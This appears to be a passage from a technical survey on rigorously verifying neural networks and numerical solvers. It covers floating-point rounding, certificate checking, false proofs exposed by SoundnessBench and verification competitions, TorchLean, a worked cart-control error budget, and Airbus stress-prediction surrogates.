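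Neither technique covers the deployed network unless the proof also accounts for that network's rounding. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) used outward rounding to recheck most of their certificates for sequence models. They state that the certificates apply to the network in real arithmetic, not to a deployed 32-bit version.

### Fixing the order and precision

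If the deployed network always adds in one known order, a verifier can follow that order and the interval argument works again. GPUs do not normally guarantee a fixed order. *CoRun* (2026) describes how a GPU program may split a sum among more processors when the batch is small, which changes the order. A *batch-invariant* program uses the same order whatever the batch size.

Estimates of the cost vary widely:

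- *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early implementation reduced a language model's throughput by about 61.5%, and that later engineering lowered the loss to about 34%.
- *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) puts the loss for matrix multiplication alone at about 20%.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's report on a large language model, describes the overhead of its batch-invariant programs as minimal.

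These figures show that a fixed order is practical even for very large systems. Because they come from different models and baselines, they are not evidence that the overhead has fallen steadily.

The order of addition may also differ between types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that divides each sum according to its length alone and adds the parts in a fixed sequence. With this method, the outputs of linear layers were identical to the last bit on three types of GPU for every matrix shape tested.

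A network can return the same output every time and still be wrong. In double precision, computing 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right always gives 0, although the exact answer is 1. Fixing the order of operations helps a proof only if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules, which commercial libraries often do not disclose. *TAO* (2025) mentions tools that work out the order from a library's outputs. A software update could change that order, so the certificate should name the exact versions it covers.

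An engineer could instead make the order of addition irrelevant by adding exactly and rounding once at the end. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* reports that, for double-precision numbers, this requires a register of 2,098 bits for a sum and 4,288 bits for a dot product. Exact addition takes several times the usual work.

Another option is to verify the program's code directly, including its order of operations. The general software verifiers that produced the false proofs mentioned at the start work this way. In tests by Manino and colleagues, they gave a correct verdict on only 11% of the problems on average and could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

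### Fixed-point networks

Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding floating point by using quantized networks, which store numbers as integers with a fixed scale. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to achieve practical soundness. Integer addition is exact in any order as long as nothing overflows. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so a 32-bit register can hold the sum of more than 130,000 such products without overflowing. The network still rounds when it rescales the result for the next layer, but at a known point and by a known rule.

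Quantization changes the network. If an engineer rounds each weight to the nearest 1/128, each weight can be off by up to 1/256. The weighted sum in a neuron with 784 inputs between 0 and 1 can then change by up to 784/256, or about 3.1. An engineer who has already verified the original network must add this error to the chain as a new link, and a bound that large would probably make the proof fail. Verifying the quantized network directly avoids the extra link, but the verifier must then model the integer arithmetic and rescaling exactly as the device performs them.

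## Checking the finished certificate and the software that produced it

A chain of surrogates needs a proved error bound for every link, and these bounds accumulate. Engineers can sometimes avoid the accumulation by using any approximation to find a candidate answer and checking the candidate once, rigorously, against the original equations. Errors in the search don't matter, because the check depends only on the candidate. Fixed-point and dual certificates work this way for decision processes and linear programs. But the check is also a computation, so its result is only as reliable as the software that performs it.

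### From a residual to an error bound

Take √2, the positive root of F(x) = x² − 2, and suppose that a program returns 1.414. The *residual* is the amount by which this value fails to satisfy the equation:

1.414² − 2 = −0.000604

F is negative at 1.41 and positive at 1.42, so the root lies between them. On that interval the derivative 2x is at least 2.82, so F changes by at least 2.82 times the distance between any two points. The distance from 1.414 to the root is therefore at most

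0.000604 / 2.82 < 0.000215

This calculation doesn't depend on how the program found 1.414. A worse guess, such as 1.412, would only widen the bound to about 0.0022.

A small residual doesn't prove that a root is nearby unless we also check the derivative. The equation x² + 0.000001 = 0 has no real root, yet the guess x = 0 leaves a residual of only 0.000001. The derivative is 0 at that guess, so we can't use the residual to bound the distance to a root.

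For a system that changes over time, the error also depends on how strongly the system magnifies small differences. Suppose a computed path satisfies dx/dt = f(x) with a residual of at most r at every moment, and f has Lipschitz constant L. After a time T, the error is at most

r(e^{LT} − 1)/L

This is the continuous-time form of the earlier error recursion. With L = 1 per second and r = 10^−10, the bound is about 0.000002 after 10 seconds but more than 1,000 after 30 seconds. Checking the finished certificate removes errors introduced by the search, but the equation itself can still make errors grow.

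*Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) encloses the solution of an equation du/dt = f(t, u) between two curves. The lower curve starts at or below the true starting value, and its slope is never greater than f evaluated on the curve. The upper curve satisfies the opposite conditions. For du/dt = −u with u(0) = 1, the curves 1 − t and 1 − t + t²/2 meet these conditions, which proves that u(0.1) lies between 0.9 and 0.905.

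In their method, one neural network approximates the solution and two others learn how far below and above it to place the curves. Interval arithmetic then checks the inequalities over the whole time range, splitting any interval on which the check fails. This check uses the differential equation itself, regardless of how the networks were trained. They tested the method on three nonlinear equations.

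### Tucker's proof about the Lorenz equations

Long simulations of chaotic systems suffer badly from error growth. The best-known example is a simplified model of atmospheric convection that Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Computed paths of the Lorenz equations trace a butterfly-shaped *attractor*, a set that draws in nearby paths. But small errors grow so quickly that a computed path soon differs greatly from the true one, and for decades nobody could prove that the equations really have a chaotic attractor. Stephen Smale included the question in his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

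Warwick Tucker answered it in 1999 with a computer-assisted proof that follows each path only briefly. Simulations suggested a region of the plane z = 27 to which paths keep returning. Tucker's program covered the region with small rectangles and used outward-rounded interval arithmetic to enclose the places where paths from each rectangle next return to the plane. All these enclosures lay inside the region, so a path that starts in the region keeps returning to it unless it converges to the stationary point at the origin. The program also checked that the returns stretch the region enough to make the motion chaotic.

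Step-by-step calculation fails close to the origin, where a path can stay arbitrarily long. Tucker used an approximate formula there, with a proved bound on its error.

Errors in the original simulations do not affect the proof, which is about Lorenz's equations themselves, with the coefficients above. The proof does depend on Tucker's program. Fabian Immler later repeated the numerical part of the proof with a solver he had proved correct in Isabelle/HOL.

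### Barrier functions and contraction metrics

Tucker's check covers all future time because it concerns a region instead of a single path. A *control barrier function* has the same advantage. It is a function B of the state that is negative at every unsafe state. Wherever B ≥ 0, some allowed command must satisfy

dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When B reaches 0, this command stops it from falling further, so the system can stay in the region where B ≥ 0.

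For the emergency brake in continuous time, B can be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance under full braking:

B = d − v²/15.86

Full braking reduces the speed by 7.93 metres per second every second, so dB/dt = −v + 2v × 7.93/15.86 = 0 and the condition holds. Half braking (u = 0.5) reduces it by only 5.23 metres per second every second, and at a speed of 30 metres per second B falls at about 10 metres per second. A valid barrier function of this kind proves that some command keeps the vehicle safe, but the engineer still has to show that the deployed controller gives such a command.

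When B is a neural network, the verifier has to bound its slope as well as its value. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* extends the usual bounds to the slope, which by the chain rule is a product with one matrix per layer. If a ≥ a_min and b ≥ b_min, then multiplying out (a − a_min)(b − b_min) ≥ 0 gives

ab ≥ a_min·b + a·b_min − a_min·b_min

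The right-hand side is linear in a and b. On each small region of the state space, such inequalities and bounds on the equations of motion together give a linear condition that implies the true condition.

The finished check applies to the barrier network and the written equations of motion. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark, cersyve, in which the network being verified also includes the control policy, so a proof covers the policy's commands.

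A *contraction metric* certifies that nearby paths approach each other, which keeps errors bounded in the earlier recursion. It measures distances with a matrix M(x) that may vary with x. In one dimension with M = 1, the system contracts at rate λ when the slope of f is at most −λ. For f(x) = −x − x³ the slope is −1 − 3x², so the system contracts at a rate of at least 1.

In higher dimensions, the condition is that the largest eigenvalue h(x) of a certain matrix is never positive. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, checks this on a grid. If every state is within τ of a grid point and h has Lipschitz constant L_h, it is enough that

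h ≤ −L_h·τ at every grid point

For polynomial systems and metrics, the program in Preciado computes the polynomials' coefficients as exact fractions and then bounds L_h with outward rounding. Preciado does not estimate L_h from samples.

The check can reject a valid metric if h comes too close to zero. Suppose each state variable runs from −1 to 1, L_h is 100, and h is at most −0.1 everywhere. With two variables, 1,416 grid points per variable (about 2 million in all) are enough for the check to pass, and with three, 1,734 per variable (about 5.2 billion in all) are enough.

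The certificate covers the function f given to the program. If f is a surrogate for the real system, the engineer also needs bounds on f's error and on the slope of that error. An error of 0.001·sin(10,000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 10, enough to destroy the contraction in the one-dimensional example. Preciado certified both bounds in a test where the true equations were known, but finite data alone can't supply them.

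A neural metric is sometimes unnecessary. In the experiments, a constant matrix M passed the check on the polynomial benchmark and on the smallest domain of a power-system model.

### Certified outputs of physics solvers

Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, checks simulations of an electrode that treats heart tissue with electric pulses. The certificate bounds the impedance between the electrode and a grounded boundary. It consists of a voltage field with the prescribed boundary values and a current field that conserves charge exactly. Even if these fields are inaccurate, the voltage field gives a lower bound on the impedance and the current field gives an upper bound.

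Two resistors of 1 and 3 ohms show why. When they are in series with 1 volt across the pair, the true voltages of 0.25 and 0.75 give a lower total power than any other split. A guess of 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.3²/1 + 0.7²/3 ≈ 0.253 watts, so the resistance is at least 1/0.253 ≈ 3.95 ohms. The true value is 4 ohms. When they are in parallel, the true currents give the lowest power for a fixed total current. With a total of 1 ampere, a guess of 0.7 amperes through the 1-ohm resistor and 0.3 through the 3-ohm resistor gives 0.76 watts, so the resistance is at most 0.76 ohms. The true value is 0.75 ohms.

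A small separate program checks the certificate and encloses all rounding errors. Dovelos applied it to outputs from several kinds of solver.

| Source of the output | Width of the certified interval, relative to the impedance |
|---|---|
| FEniCSx, a standard simulation package | 0.0000016% |
| Networks that predict a few coefficients, inside the training range | At most 0.0021% |
| The same kind of network, outside the training range | 0.3% to 25% |
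| Fourier neural operator, with a suitable mesh and training, inside the training range | 0.57% to 0.84% |
| Fourier neural operator, with free outputs on a very fine grid | Too wide to be informative |

Outside the training range, conformal intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time missed it in all 14 tests. The certified intervals remained valid because they do not depend on where the input came from. The problem in the last row arises because some grid cells are only 1 nanometre thick. An error of a millionth of a volt across such a cell produces a false electric field of 1,000 volts per metre.

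Dovelos also put five plausible one-line bugs into a correct solver. The answers still converged as the grid became finer, so all five bugs passed the usual convergence test, but the certificate check caught them all. In the hardest case, the solver insulated a boundary it should have grounded. The impedance was wrong by only 0.2%, but the voltage field did not have the prescribed value at that boundary.

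These checks test a solver against the written specification, which fixes the geometry, the boundary conditions and the conductivity of tissue and blood. They show that the solver solved the specified problem correctly, even if a particular patient's heart has a different conductivity.

### From a neural network to a proof assistant

*Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision* (Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster, 2026) combines a neural search, interval arithmetic and a proof assistant to study waves that travel along the surface of deep water without changing shape, under gravity and surface tension. A neural network searches for the wave's profile and speed by reducing the residual of the governing equation, without training on example waves.

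The search and the certification proceed as follows:

1. Start from a known type of high wave, and let the network vary the surface tension to reach new candidates.
2. Freeze one candidate as an explicit finite formula, so that the network is no longer involved.
3. Enclose the candidate's residual with interval arithmetic over the whole wave. The enclosure covers rounding, the omitted high frequencies, and everything that happens between grid points.
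4. Use Lean, a proof assistant, to check the mathematical argument that turns these numerical bounds into a theorem about the residual.

The resulting bound on the frozen candidate's residual in the water-wave equation is close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic. Shavit and colleagues did not prove that an exact solution exists near the candidate, which would require a further argument. In terms of the √2 example, they have a counterpart to the residual 0.000604 but not to the derivative bound 2.82.

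A large language model helped substantially with both the interval program and the Lean proof. Lean checks every deduction in the proof, so it catches any errors in the model's reasoning there. Lean does not check the interval program, which is hundreds of lines of code using Arb, a library for rigorous arithmetic. Shavit and colleagues identify the program's numerical bounds as the part a reader still has to trust.

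### False proofs that no competitor could refute

General-purpose network verifiers are much larger than these checkers, and most of them give only a verdict. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had verified every case in a benchmark of Vision Transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. No participant found a counterexample for any case. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver it used.

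Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark to expose such errors. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs, chosen in advance, while classifying nearby inputs correctly. The training kept the planted misclassifications slight and used repeated attacks to remove others that were easy to find. A planted counterexample counted as hidden only if strong automated attacks failed to find it, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples, and any claimed proof of a property that one of them violates is false. The benchmark also included cases without planted counterexamples so that developers could not assume every property was false.

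The benchmark exposed bugs in three verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each had a mode, out of two, that reported all nine properties as proved. Both tools gave the same wrong answers because they rely on the same library, auto_LiRPA, for their bounds, so comparing their results would not have revealed the error.

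The mistake concerned *average pooling*, a layer that replaces each small window of inputs with its average. The library always treated the stride, the distance from the start of one window to the start of the next, as equal to the window's width. When the stride is smaller, the windows overlap and one input affects several averages. In those cases the library returned, without warning, bounds that did not hold for the actual network. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

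Marabou's false proofs occurred on networks with tanh activations and on Vision Transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to an external optimisation solver, but the exact cause remained unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs in these tests, but neither supported Vision Transformers. A verifier that passes the benchmark may still have errors that the benchmark's networks don't trigger.

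### Competition results in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition included a version of SoundnessBench in which every property is false (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It also included a benchmark of 100 logic puzzles written as networks, half of them solvable, so the correct verdicts are known.

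The organisers found that some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another because of floating-point rounding. They therefore scored the 2025 results twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing a tolerance of 10^−6. The table shows how many of the selected tools' results counted as incorrect in the main track.

| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
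| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| Agate | Did not compete | Did not compete | 955 |

The tolerance raised the total number of errors in 2025 from 62 to 495. All 433 additional errors were claimed proofs that a newly accepted counterexample contradicted. SobolBox accounted for most of them, and its developer describes its proofs as unsound because they rely on sampling.

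But a tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong. Suppose a network's output must stay below 1, and its true maximum is 0.9999995. The property holds, but a checker with a tolerance of 10^−6 would accept the input that produces this maximum as a counterexample. In 2026, the organisers therefore required a violation with no tolerance, computed in one fixed software environment, before a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof. A counterexample whose output fell short of a violation by up to 10^−4 still earned full points but could not overturn a proof. The fixed environment makes borderline decisions repeatable but not exact, because it also rounds.

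The 2026 counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they do not directly measure soundness. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples.

The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It solved 3,108 cases in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and had no incorrect results. The absence of incorrect results is encouraging but limited evidence that its proofs are sound, because the two benchmarks built to expose false proofs, the logic puzzles and SoundnessBench, made up only 160 of the 3,373 cases.

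### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also give evidence for each verdict. If a property is false, one counterexample is enough, since anyone can run it through the network. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the harder case, in which the verifier must show that no counterexample exists. The proof is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch.

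Take the earlier network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and suppose we want to prove that y stays below 1.1 for x in [−1, 1]. The proof splits the inputs at 0:

- If x ≥ 0, then y = x. Combining this with x ≤ 1 and the assumed violation y ≥ 1.1 gives 1 ≥ 1.1, a contradiction.
- If x ≤ 0, then y = −x. Combining this with x ≥ −1 and y ≥ 1.1 gives the same contradiction.

A checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the arithmetic in each is correct. It would detect a bug that made the verifier skip the second case. It would also detect a bug that made the verifier use the wrong equation for a layer, provided the checker read the network correctly.

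*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores the multipliers as fractions, so the checker makes no rounding errors. It also proves that when linear constraints in d variables contradict each other, at most d + 1 of them are needed to show it. This limits the size of the certificate at each branch, but the tree can still have very many branches. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses similar exact checks, and closes a branch only with a confirmed counterexample or an accepted certificate.

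A proof of this kind can also cover a link in the chain. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) replaces the network with a simpler one that allows at least the same outputs. One part of the proof shows that the simpler network satisfies the property, and the other shows that it encloses the original. The search for a suitable simpler network can use any fast verifier, because the method produces a proof only after the search succeeds.

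Few tools offer such proofs. Zhou and colleagues note that existing methods can test only particular verifiers. Both competition reports call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) connects network verifiers to proof assistants through a tool called Vehicle, but leaves importing the verifiers' proofs to future work.

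### TorchLean and what remains to be trusted

Even a perfect proof can be about the wrong network. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to a standard file format and load the file into a verifier. Each conversion can change details, such as how a layer treats the edges of an image. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining the network once inside Lean. Training, execution and verification all use that definition, and each operation is defined mathematically, so Lean can reason about it.

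External programs may still search for bounds, which is faster. Lean then checks their certificates against the shared description of the network. If the check succeeds, a theorem guarantees that the network as defined in Lean has the claimed property.

An external program found strong enough bounds for 13 of 30 robustness problems for handwritten digits. TorchLean's own methods proved 6, in 14 to 23 seconds depending on the method. The other successes do not count as TorchLean proofs until Lean has checked the external bounds. Lean used the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic for these tests. Its kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, cannot reason about that arithmetic, so the six results depend on an assumption about it.

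TorchLean also includes an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic that can be used in Lean proofs, but it is slow. One training step for a controller took 1,212 seconds with this model, compared with about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

George and colleagues state which parts of their system Lean's proofs don't cover. Users have to trust those parts, along with the inputs that any such system needs.

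| Component | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | It could accept an invalid proof |
| Import of an existing network | The description in Lean could differ from the deployed network |
| Ordinary floating-point arithmetic | The hardware or compiler could behave differently from the assumption |
| Graphics processor code | It could add in another order or compute a slightly different function |
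| External libraries such as Arb | A supposedly rigorous enclosure could be too narrow |
| The theorem's statement | It could describe a weaker or different property from the one intended |

An engineer can reduce some of these risks by comparing the imported network with the deployed one on many inputs, or by computing an enclosure with two independent libraries. But no program can check whether the theorem is the one the engineer needs. Someone has to read its statement, including the input ranges, units and assumptions about the plant, and compare it with the intended use.

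## Auditing a complete chain with numbers

The links of a chain are easiest to check together in an example small enough to work by hand. In this invented one, a cart on a rail has to move to a mark. Let x(k) be its position after k steps in metres from the mark, positive on the right and negative on the left. At each step, a network turns the reading of a position sensor into a command u, and the cart moves by

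x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u

The cart starts within 1 metre of the mark. We want to prove that it is within 0.15 metres after 20 steps.

| Original | Surrogate | Largest error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | −0.4y, where y is the sensor reading | 0.02 in the command, for readings from −2 to 2 | Proof |
| Sensor reading | True position | 0.05 metres throughout a run, with probability 99% | Conformal bound from recorded runs |
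| Floating-point arithmetic | Exact arithmetic | 10^−5 in the command | Proof |

### From the links to a certificate

Let s be the sensor's error, n the network's and r the rounding error. The command is then u = −0.4(x + s) + n + r, and substituting it into the equation of motion gives

x(k+1) = 0.8·x(k) − 0.2s + 0.5n + 0.5r

The sensor and the network each disturb the cart by at most 0.01 metres per step, and rounding by at most 0.000005, for a total of 0.020005. Since the loop multiplies the old position by 0.8, the earlier error recursion gives

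|x(20)| ≤ 0.8^20 + 0.020005 × (1 − 0.8^20)/0.2 ≈ 0.110

We also have to check that the readings stay between −1.05 and 1.05, where the network's error bound holds. A cart within 1 metre of the mark is within 0.8 + 0.020005 metres one step later, so it never gets further away than 1 metre, and the readings stay in that range.

This argument holds in every run where the sensor error stays within 0.05, so the cart meets the requirement with probability at least 99%. As with other conformal bounds, the 99% is an average over runs, so the probability could be lower for carts that always start exactly 1 metre away.

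The next table breaks down the bound of 0.110 by source. Its last column shows how large each limit could be before the proof failed, with the others unchanged.

| Source | Limit used | Part of the bound | Largest limit that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting distance | 1 | 0.0115 | 1.95 |
| Network | 0.02 | 0.0494 | 0.036 |
| Sensor | 0.05 | 0.0494 | 0.090 |
| Rounding | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.016 |

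The result would still hold if the rounding error were 1,600 times larger, but not if the network's error doubled. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the evidence for the network.

### Breaking one link at a time

If the 99% applies to each sensor reading instead of to a whole run, the union bound guarantees only 80% for a run of 20 readings, although the figure of 0.110 is still correct. Calibrating on whole runs would fix this. A physical limit on the sensor's error would also help. If a reading can never be wrong by more than 0.5 metres, even nine readings that bad at the start of a run leave the cart within 0.144 metres of the mark at the end, because the loop shrinks old errors. Only the last 11 readings then have to be accurate to within 0.05 metres, and the guarantee rises to 89%.

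Suppose that the network's error of 0.02 was only the largest error seen in a test, and that the true maximum is 0.04. The engineer still calculates 0.110, but the valid bound is 0.160, which is too large to prove the requirement. The cart can then miss its target. If the network's command is always 0.04 too high and the sensor always reads 0.05 too low, a cart that starts at x = 1 ends 0.160 metres from the mark.

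The domain condition fails if the cart starts at x = 2, because the sensor can then report 2.05, where nobody has bounded the network's error. The formula still gives a bound of 0.122 for x = 2, which looks acceptable but isn't justified. If the network commands 0.5 at 2.05 instead of about −0.82, the cart moves away from the mark to 2.25, where the certificate doesn't apply either.

The engineer could extend the network's proof to readings of 2.05, or have the software replace any reading above 2 with 2 and any below −2 with −2. This replacement never increases the sensor error as long as the cart itself is within 2 metres of the mark. Similarly, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, says in its 2024 guidance on machine learning that a system should monitor whether its inputs are inside the domain for which its performance is guaranteed.

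### Questions for an audit

These failures suggest the following questions, in this order:

1. Which object did the engineer verify? In the example it is a formula with error bounds, and the result reaches the cart only through the three replacements. If the object is a network, the answer should also specify exact arithmetic or the deployed program, which *No Soundness in the Real World* treats as different problems.
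2. On which domain does the result hold? The answer should cover the starting states, the inputs to every surrogate and the length of time.
3. Which errors did the engineer prove, and which did they only measure? In the example, only the sensor's bound comes from measurements.
4. Which probabilities did the engineer combine, and what does each one refer to? It may be a single reading, a whole run, or an average over calibrations.
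5. What did the engineer leave out? The example assumes that the equation of motion is exact. A slight slope that pushed the cart 0.01 metres per step would raise the bound to 0.160, as much as doubling the network's error did.

A guarantee that holds for 100% of its domain still covers only that domain. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compress the tables of two simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems into small networks. They run the networks at every point of a grid and store the correct answer wherever a network is wrong, so the combined system is correct at every grid point. Between grid points, the system uses the answer for the nearest one, and the guarantee does not cover those states. The horizontal version also fixes both aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second, whereas the standards for the full system cover speeds up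 to 600 knots.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests similar questions about a system's domain and the evidence for its safety. It adds others, such as who can override the system and how its operators will notice that the incoming data have changed. It also suggests that a software tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A separate certificate checker could do this for the properties it checks.

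### Airbus's networks for predicting stress

Airlines maintain an aircraft's structure on a schedule based on conservative assumptions about how the whole fleet flies. Airbus wants to adapt the schedule to each aircraft's actual flights, which requires calculating the stresses in its parts from the loads on every flight. The usual simulations are too slow, so Airbus is developing networks to imitate them.

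In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) verified research prototypes of these networks. Each prototype predicts 81 stresses from 216 loads, using two hidden layers of 165 neurons. They checked *local stability*, which requires that no predicted stress changes by more than 5% when each load changes by up to 5%. For predictions of magnitude 10 or less, in the network's normalised units, the permitted change is 1.

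Stability was checked around 1,000 test points in three stages. An adversarial attack searched for violations, linear bound propagation was used to try to prove the remaining points stable, and a mixed-integer program resolved those still undecided.

| Training | Violations found by attack | Proved by linear bounds | Proved by mixed-integer program | Time, all stages | Time, mixed-integer program alone |
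|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes through the data | 442 | 554 | 4 | 17 s | 267 s |
| 500 passes | 448 | 529 | 23 | 320 s | 1,091 s |

The combined method decided every point and was much faster than the mixed-integer program alone. It also showed that longer training had not made the network more stable.

Local stability compares the network's predictions only with one another. A network that predicted zero stress for all loads would pass at every point, so the 558 proofs for the first network are not evidence that its predictions are accurate. The 442 violations don't show that they are inaccurate either, because even a perfect surrogate can violate the property. Suppose the true stress is the sum of two loads, 200 and −150, which is 50. If each load changes by 5%, the stress can reach 210 − 142.5 = 67.5, an increase of 35%. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest investigating whether looser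 limits are feasible.

*Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes later attempts to train networks for stability. One chart has a separate region for networks that are "stable but not accurate". One method trained separate networks for five problematic outputs, using proved bounds during training, and reduced the success rate of attacks by 5 to 10%.

Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs also cover only the surroundings of a finite number of points, not the whole range of possible loads. If the 1,000 points are independent samples of real use, we can estimate with 95% confidence that the first network is stable at between 53% and 59% of points in real use. This estimate is statistical, even though each result behind it is a proof.

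### From the surrogate to the aircraft part

In EASA's guidance on surrogate models, *verification* means checking a model mathematically against a reference model, and *validation* means comparing a model with measurements. The stability proofs do neither, because the property they prove involves only the network.

| Link | What the stability study established |
|---|---|
| Predictions for slightly different loads | Stability proved or disproved around each of 1,000 points |
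| Network and stress simulation | No error bound |
| Stress simulation and actual part | No error bound |
| Predicted stress and maintenance decision | Outside the study |

EASA asks a company that uses a surrogate to record how accurate the reference model is, and to identify and reduce the extra uncertainty that the surrogate adds. Both matter because the errors compound. Suppose the network underestimates the simulated stress by 3%, and the simulation underestimates the real stress by 4%. If fatigue damage grows with the fourth power of stress, the real damage would be about a third higher than predicted. EASA is still developing its guidance and invited comments until August on a version that also covers advanced automation (EASA, 2026).

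Baris, O'Higgins and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling the Journey Towards Condition Based Maintenance for Airframe*, describe the larger process at Airbus, from flight recordings through loads and fatigue to maintenance. They treat stability and consistent accuracy as separate properties. They also want to keep classical methods as a back-up and have fatigue engineers control the results. These safeguards could catch a bad prediction, but they don't provide the missing error bounds.

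The link between a surrogate and its reference model can sometimes be proved. In *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) train networks that never underestimate a reference function, provided that the function never decreases as an input increases. The stopping distance from earlier, v²/15.86, has this property. For speeds between 29 and 30 metres per second, their method would require the network's prediction at 29 to be at least the true distance at 30, which is 56.7 metres. They also restrict the network to non-negative weights and increasing activation functions, so its prediction cannot fall as the speed rises. The prediction is therefore at least 56.7 metres throughout the interval, and the true distance never exceeds that value.

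This guarantee can make a network much less accurate. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) reports a root-mean-square error of 445.7 on industrial data for a network with the guarantee, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary network. The method also becomes impractical for functions that vary with many inputs, so it is unlikely to work for 216 loads.

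Ducoffe also presents a statistical alternative that does not need the function to be increasing. The engineer raises all the network's predictions by a fixed amount, just large enough to remove every underestimate in a calibration set. With 181,000 calibration samples, the corrected network underestimates the braking distance in at most 0.04% of cases, at a confidence level of 99.9999999%. An ordinary network without the correction underestimated it in about 55% of test cases. Ducoffe notes that the meaning of the percentage depends on the choice of domain.

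Both methods compare a surrogate with a reference model. For the aircraft part, the engineer would also have to compare the stress simulation with measurements from structural tests.
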